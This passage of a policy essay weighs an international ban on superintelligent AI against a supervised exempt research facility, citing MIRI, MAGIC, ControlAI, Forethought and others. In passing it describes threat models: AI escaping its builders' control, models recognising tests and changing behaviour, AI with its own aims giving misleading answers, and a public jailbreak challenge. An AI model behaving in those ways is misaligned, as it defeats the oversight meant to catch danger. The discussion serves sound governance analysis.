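The greater danger is how the target would respond. A promise by the other members not to retaliate does not bind a state that has left the agreement or never joined. The past attacks that Scher and colleagues cite were on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and together they held about 90% of the world's AI cluster capacity in 2025. The threat of bombing data centres would deter them only if each believed the other might do it, but a misunderstanding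 could then be disastrous. The war over Iraq's supposed weapons followed months of public debate and inspections, but a government worried about a seized AI site might have only days to judge the evidence.

*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* replies that a race without an agreement could also lead to war, because states would try to sabotage each other's projects before a rival gained a decisive advantage. The reply is fair if governments come to see superintelligence as decisive, since they would then have a motive to attack with or without a treaty. An agreement would at least give them inspectors' reports and an established way to ask for an explanation. If governments do not see superintelligence as decisive, a treaty that authorises attacks would add a cause of war.

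The risk of war depends partly on the breakout time, which is how long a seized site would need to finish a forbidden run. If it needs a year, other governments can first try negotiation and sanctions and check whether their evidence is right, but if it needs only a week, they may feel they have to attack before they are sure. Having fewer chips in each country would lengthen the breakout time, and so lower the risk of both war and a successful breakout.

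## Whether supervision is safer than a ban

Whether supervision is safer than a ban depends on what the supervised machine computes. Weather forecasts, protein models and general-purpose AI could all run on similar chips, but most arguments for or against an exception to the ban apply to only one or two of them.

### Weather forecasts and other simulations

The danger of a weather-forecasting computer is that its owner could use it to train an AI that escapes human control. Destroying the computer would remove that danger but also end its forecasts. When the United States withheld a second supercomputer from India, India built its own machines, which the United States could not inspect.

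Supervision is therefore safer for simulations if inspectors can distinguish them from training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's current sensor could usually distinguish AI training from other work, at least on a single chip. The other objections hardly apply, since an AI company could not use a meteorological office's permit to argue for its own, and a stolen simulation program would not help anyone train a language model. The host could still seize the machine, but MIRI accepts that risk too, so its ban and a supervised regime would treat simulations in almost the same way.

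### Narrow AI and the dangers of biology

A narrow model does one kind of task, such as reading medical scans or predicting the shapes of proteins. Even people who want strict limits on AI usually want to keep these models. Hausenloy and colleagues, who proposed MAGIC, would not restrict medical imaging or fraud detection. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. It proposes capping the computation used to train and run AI, but would allow "Tool AI", which avoids that combination.

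The argument that nobody can control such systems is weak when applied to a model trained only on protein data, but it gets stronger if people connect narrow models to each other. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, but a general model that can use a protein model and a robot laboratory may regain much of the generality that each tool lacks. Exceptions for narrow models also invite false claims, since a company could describe a general model as a medical one, and reviewers would have to examine the training data to tell the difference.

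In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill objects that earlier plans for an international project, including his own, overlook the value of speeding up helpful abilities. He would restrict the most dangerous work, above all AI that automates AI research, and encourage systems that help societies make good decisions. He thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more danger from harmful abilities to get more benefit from helpful ones. His approach works only if developers can separate the two kinds of ability. An AI that reasons well about policy may also reason well about how to train a better AI, and nobody has shown how to get the first ability without the second.

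Some models trained only on biological data bring dangers of their own, though many biological tools add little risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine designers could use it to prepare for an outbreak, but someone else could use it to design a worse virus.

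Carter and Butchello sort the tools into four levels of risk and would release only the lowest level openly. For the others, users would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at higher levels. Developers could relax the checks somewhat for people who use a model through an online interface, because the developer keeps the weights and can monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back.

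Withholding only the weights may not be enough. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with the program and the training data can build an equivalent model, unless the computation is too expensive. For a model like the South Korean institute's, the computation would cost about $500,000, which many governments and companies could afford.

For this danger, a ban on large training runs is a poor substitute for supervision. The Korean model needs only half the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's prohibition begins, and a smaller model might be harmful enough. The danger depends on who can use the finished model, which a limit on computation does not control but a licence can, through conditions on access.

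### The dispute over MAGIC's exemption

The two sides disagree mainly about general AI research. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". They argue that a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training, so testing it after it is finished is too late. In their view, the world therefore needs one tightly controlled facility whose staff can stop a training run at once.

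Miotti's treaty draft does not include a supervised facility exempt from the ban, and one reader of the draft thought that including it would have been a very bad idea. The reader argued that if nobody knows how to build an AI safely, it makes no difference whether a company, an army or an international body builds it, because the AI could escape from any of them. The reader also objected that if the threshold for banned computation is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If the threshold is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the exempt facility should not cross it either.

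A compute limit for thousands of uninspected sites has to be lower than a limit for one inspected site, because it must allow for hidden runs and unreported improvements in training methods. The dilemma wrongly assumes that one threshold suits both. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP includes such a margin, since developers have already completed far larger runs without a catastrophe. A supervised facility could therefore train some models above the general limit that were no more capable than existing ones. It matters who builds models in that range, because a cautious laboratory can keep the weights offline and discard a worrying model, while a company in a race has reasons to sell it.

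The reader's objection is much stronger for models more capable than any that exist today. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. International staff would develop AI more slowly, but they would be no better at telling where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues also reject licensing because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". By contrast, the treaty outlined in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would let safety institutes pause development when the risk becomes unacceptable, which assumes that they can tell when this happens. They could pause it in time only if the danger grew gradually and showed up in tests.

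Nobody knows whether supervision would be safer than a ban. MAGIC would require proof that a model is safe before building a stronger one. If its staff kept strictly to this rule, the facility might never get beyond today's models, and it would be hardly more dangerous or useful than a ban. The greater risk is that they would relax the rule. After ten years and several billion dollars, member governments would want results, and the staff could easily begin to accept evidence that a model is probably safe instead of requiring proof.

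The reader also argued that people can accept a rule that forbids everyone to go further, even to cure cancer, but will not accept being told to leave a dangerous technology to a more responsible group. Past exceptions give mixed evidence. The two smallpox collections were supposed to be temporary and still exist, because the governments that hold them want to keep them. The small facilities that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, by contrast, have not led states to demand large ones. Syria, which used sarin in 2017 after joining the convention, hid part of its programme instead of asking for a bigger exception. But a state gains little from a few kilograms of nerve agent for testing gas masks. An exemption for the world's most capable AI would be worth far more, so the smallpox case is probably the better guide.

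### Leaks, researchers and concentrated power

An exempt facility would also keep improving AI research methods, and those methods could leak. If they became three times as efficient each year and leaked after two years, an outsider could do as much with its chips as it previously could with nine times as many. Under a ban, this research would stop, at least in the open.

Supporters of an exception can reply that the researchers would still be there under a ban. Scher estimated in 2025 that there were about 100,000 of them, including people at hardware companies and outside the top AI companies. Scher worries that the American and Chinese governments would each hide some chips before inspectors arrived and recruit leading scientists for a secret project. A supervised project would give some of those scientists legal work and let inspectors notice if they left.

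One precedent is an international centre in Moscow that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. But those scientists did not have to keep designing weapons to be paid, and MIRI would likewise pay former AI developers to do safer work. The exempt facility has an advantage only if the best researchers would refuse such work but accept a job there. Even then, it might employ a few hundred people out of many thousands. Knowing where the researchers are will also matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

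A single facility could concentrate power as well as knowledge. Forethought argues that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government without anyone planning it. It therefore wants its proposed coalition of democracies to run the project under temporary arrangements and give other countries credible assurances about their sovereignty. This would be a lot to ask of China, which would be outside the coalition and unable to enforce the assurances.

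Forethought also sees advantages in the same monopoly, because a project without competitors could pause for months at a time and protect its weights more easily. Scher and colleagues compare the danger with the outcome they expect without an agreement, in which between one and ten people at a private company would control the first superintelligence. On that comparison, a facility answerable to many governments looks better than the present course. A ban that holds looks better still, because nobody would control a superintelligence, although the ban's inspectors would have considerable powers over researchers and computers.

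How serious the danger is depends on whether one project could gain a decisive lead. Some scholars doubt that it could, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. If that is right, a shared facility would have less power to abuse, but there would also be less reason to give it a monopoly.

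### Whether safety research needs larger models

The best reason for an exempt facility would be that researchers cannot make advanced AI safe without building some of it. MAGIC's staff would have started with models like GPT-4, and anyone can now download models at least as capable. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could use these models and carry out small experiments, so much of MAGIC's original programme no longer needs an exemption.

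Researchers still have plenty of unsolved problems to study in existing models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people with good incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output on ten tasks. None succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. Researchers do not need a larger model to work on that weakness, or on Finke's other example, listing all the concepts a model uses and explaining its answers from them.

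But a solution for today's models might fail on more capable ones. A model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour poses a problem that a weaker model does not, and researchers forbidden to build it can only guess how common that problem will be. Some AI companies also hope to have advanced AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, while a more capable system would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create. It might also have aims of its own and give misleading answers.

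The disagreement is partly about whether stronger models or safety research should come first. MAGIC would build stronger models to learn how to make them safe. MIRI wants a record of success in safety research before anyone builds them. If methods tested on small models usually work on larger ones, the main drawback of MIRI's order is delay. If they usually fail, a halt could last indefinitely without producing the knowledge needed to end it. Researchers could study this now by checking how well safety methods developed on 2023 models work on 2026 models.

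### What would persuade states to join

A supervised project is safer than a ban if every state would join the project and none would join the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that access to the project would attract states that could not compete on their own, because those states would share in the results and have some influence over AI development. Under a ban, they would give up future benefits in return for protection from a danger that their governments may not believe in.

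Scher cites the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a precedent, but points out that the market for those chemicals was about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion by August 2025. Substitutes that did the same job also helped the ozone agreement. Narrow AI could replace general AI for some uses, such as drug design, but not for writing software.

MIRI's proposal would give members protection and access to computers for permitted uses. This should satisfy a government that mainly wants medicine, forecasts and the AI services it already has. It would not satisfy one that wants a military advantage over its rivals, but neither would MAGIC, because a facility shared with those rivals gives nobody an advantage. An exemption for general AI would therefore help recruit only governments that want the economic benefits of stronger AI and are willing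 to share them, and nobody has tested how many such governments there are.

Leahy and Alfour suggest another way to make joining easier. Their restrictions would take effect only after enough countries had signed, so no country would have to stop first and hope the others followed. This removes the fear of being left behind, whichever kind of agreement countries choose, but not the temptation to leave later, which would grow if the halt lasted for decades and a large economic gain seemed achievable.

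### How a halt might end

Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Researchers have solved problems in AI alignment successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
- States can prevent misuse of AI and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored development project exists and proceeds with caution.

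World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a shorter halt, such as one of five years, might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most include only rules for how a dissatisfied state may leave. Finke judged possible ending conditions for an AI agreement by how well they track the real danger, how easily states could verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether similar rules have worked before.

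| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show why MIRI's fourth condition is awkward. Everyone could see whether a global project existed, but that would not show that AI had become safe. The project would only make caution easier, because it would have no competitors. Finke adds that states may not want to create a body more powerful than any one of them. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

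A fixed date has the opposite weakness. Developers who expected the limit to end could spend the last years buying chips and preparing programs, then all start at once. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, after five years a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today, or about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty ended in such a rush. Japan gave notice in 1934, designed battleships far above the 35,000-ton limit while the treaty was still in force, and started building the first in 1937.

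A supervised project could reduce the rush by testing stronger models one at a time before anyone else built them. But states could get much of the same protection by restricting chip production and research during the halt and then raising the limit in small steps, as Finke recommends. The case for a supervised project is stronger if those restrictions are likely to fail, since hidden progress would continue and somebody trustworthy would need to keep up with it.

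Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is more realistic than an unlimited halt, but a member that wants the limits to lapse has an advantage, because it could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the limits stay until governments agree that the danger has passed, so a member can keep them in force by never agreeing.

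### How the positions have changed

Andrea Miotti has moved away from the exemption he helped propose in 2023. In October 2024 his organisation ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, build stable international institutions, and only then develop powerful AI under human control. The plan still included GUARD, an international research project that one reader summarised as a single project with a ban on competitors.

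By June 2026, Miotti was calling an international prohibition the only solution, with no mention of an exempt project (Miotti, 2026, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). He argued that no technical solution was in sight, and that even if one scientist found one, another company or country could still rush ahead without it. He also warned that better algorithms and smaller chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. In September, he urged governments in TIME not to wait for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

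ControlAI has also changed what it wants to prohibit. MAGIC's moratorium banned computation above a threshold, so the facility needed an exemption to exceed it. Leahy and Alfour's plan would ban only superintelligence itself, and large projects could go ahead under supervision without an exemption. This avoids the dispute over who deserves an exemption, but inspectors would have the harder task of recognising superintelligence.

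MIRI has been more consistent. In May 2026 its summary still listed catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and separates that prediction from the policy. To justify the treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now, and they argue these points far less fully in the book. A reader who accepts the prediction could still prefer a supervised project, for instance because a ban seems more likely to collapse.

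*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills for a ban in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British members of parliament and peers asked the Prime Minister to support the British bill, introduced by Alex Sobel, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

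Some who reject both a ban and international licensing would rely on defensive technology, such as better computer security and preparation for pandemics, as societies do with many other dangers. Scher and colleagues think this would fail at least once, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may succeed before the defences are ready.

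The Trump administration wants to win the race with China and has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose such a race, that fear of a rival's lead could start a war, and that both countries could lose control of the AI they build. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the competition it is meant to win. If they are right about China, there is still time to negotiate. But their argument supports a supervised project as much as a ban, since either could stop the race if both countries kept to it.
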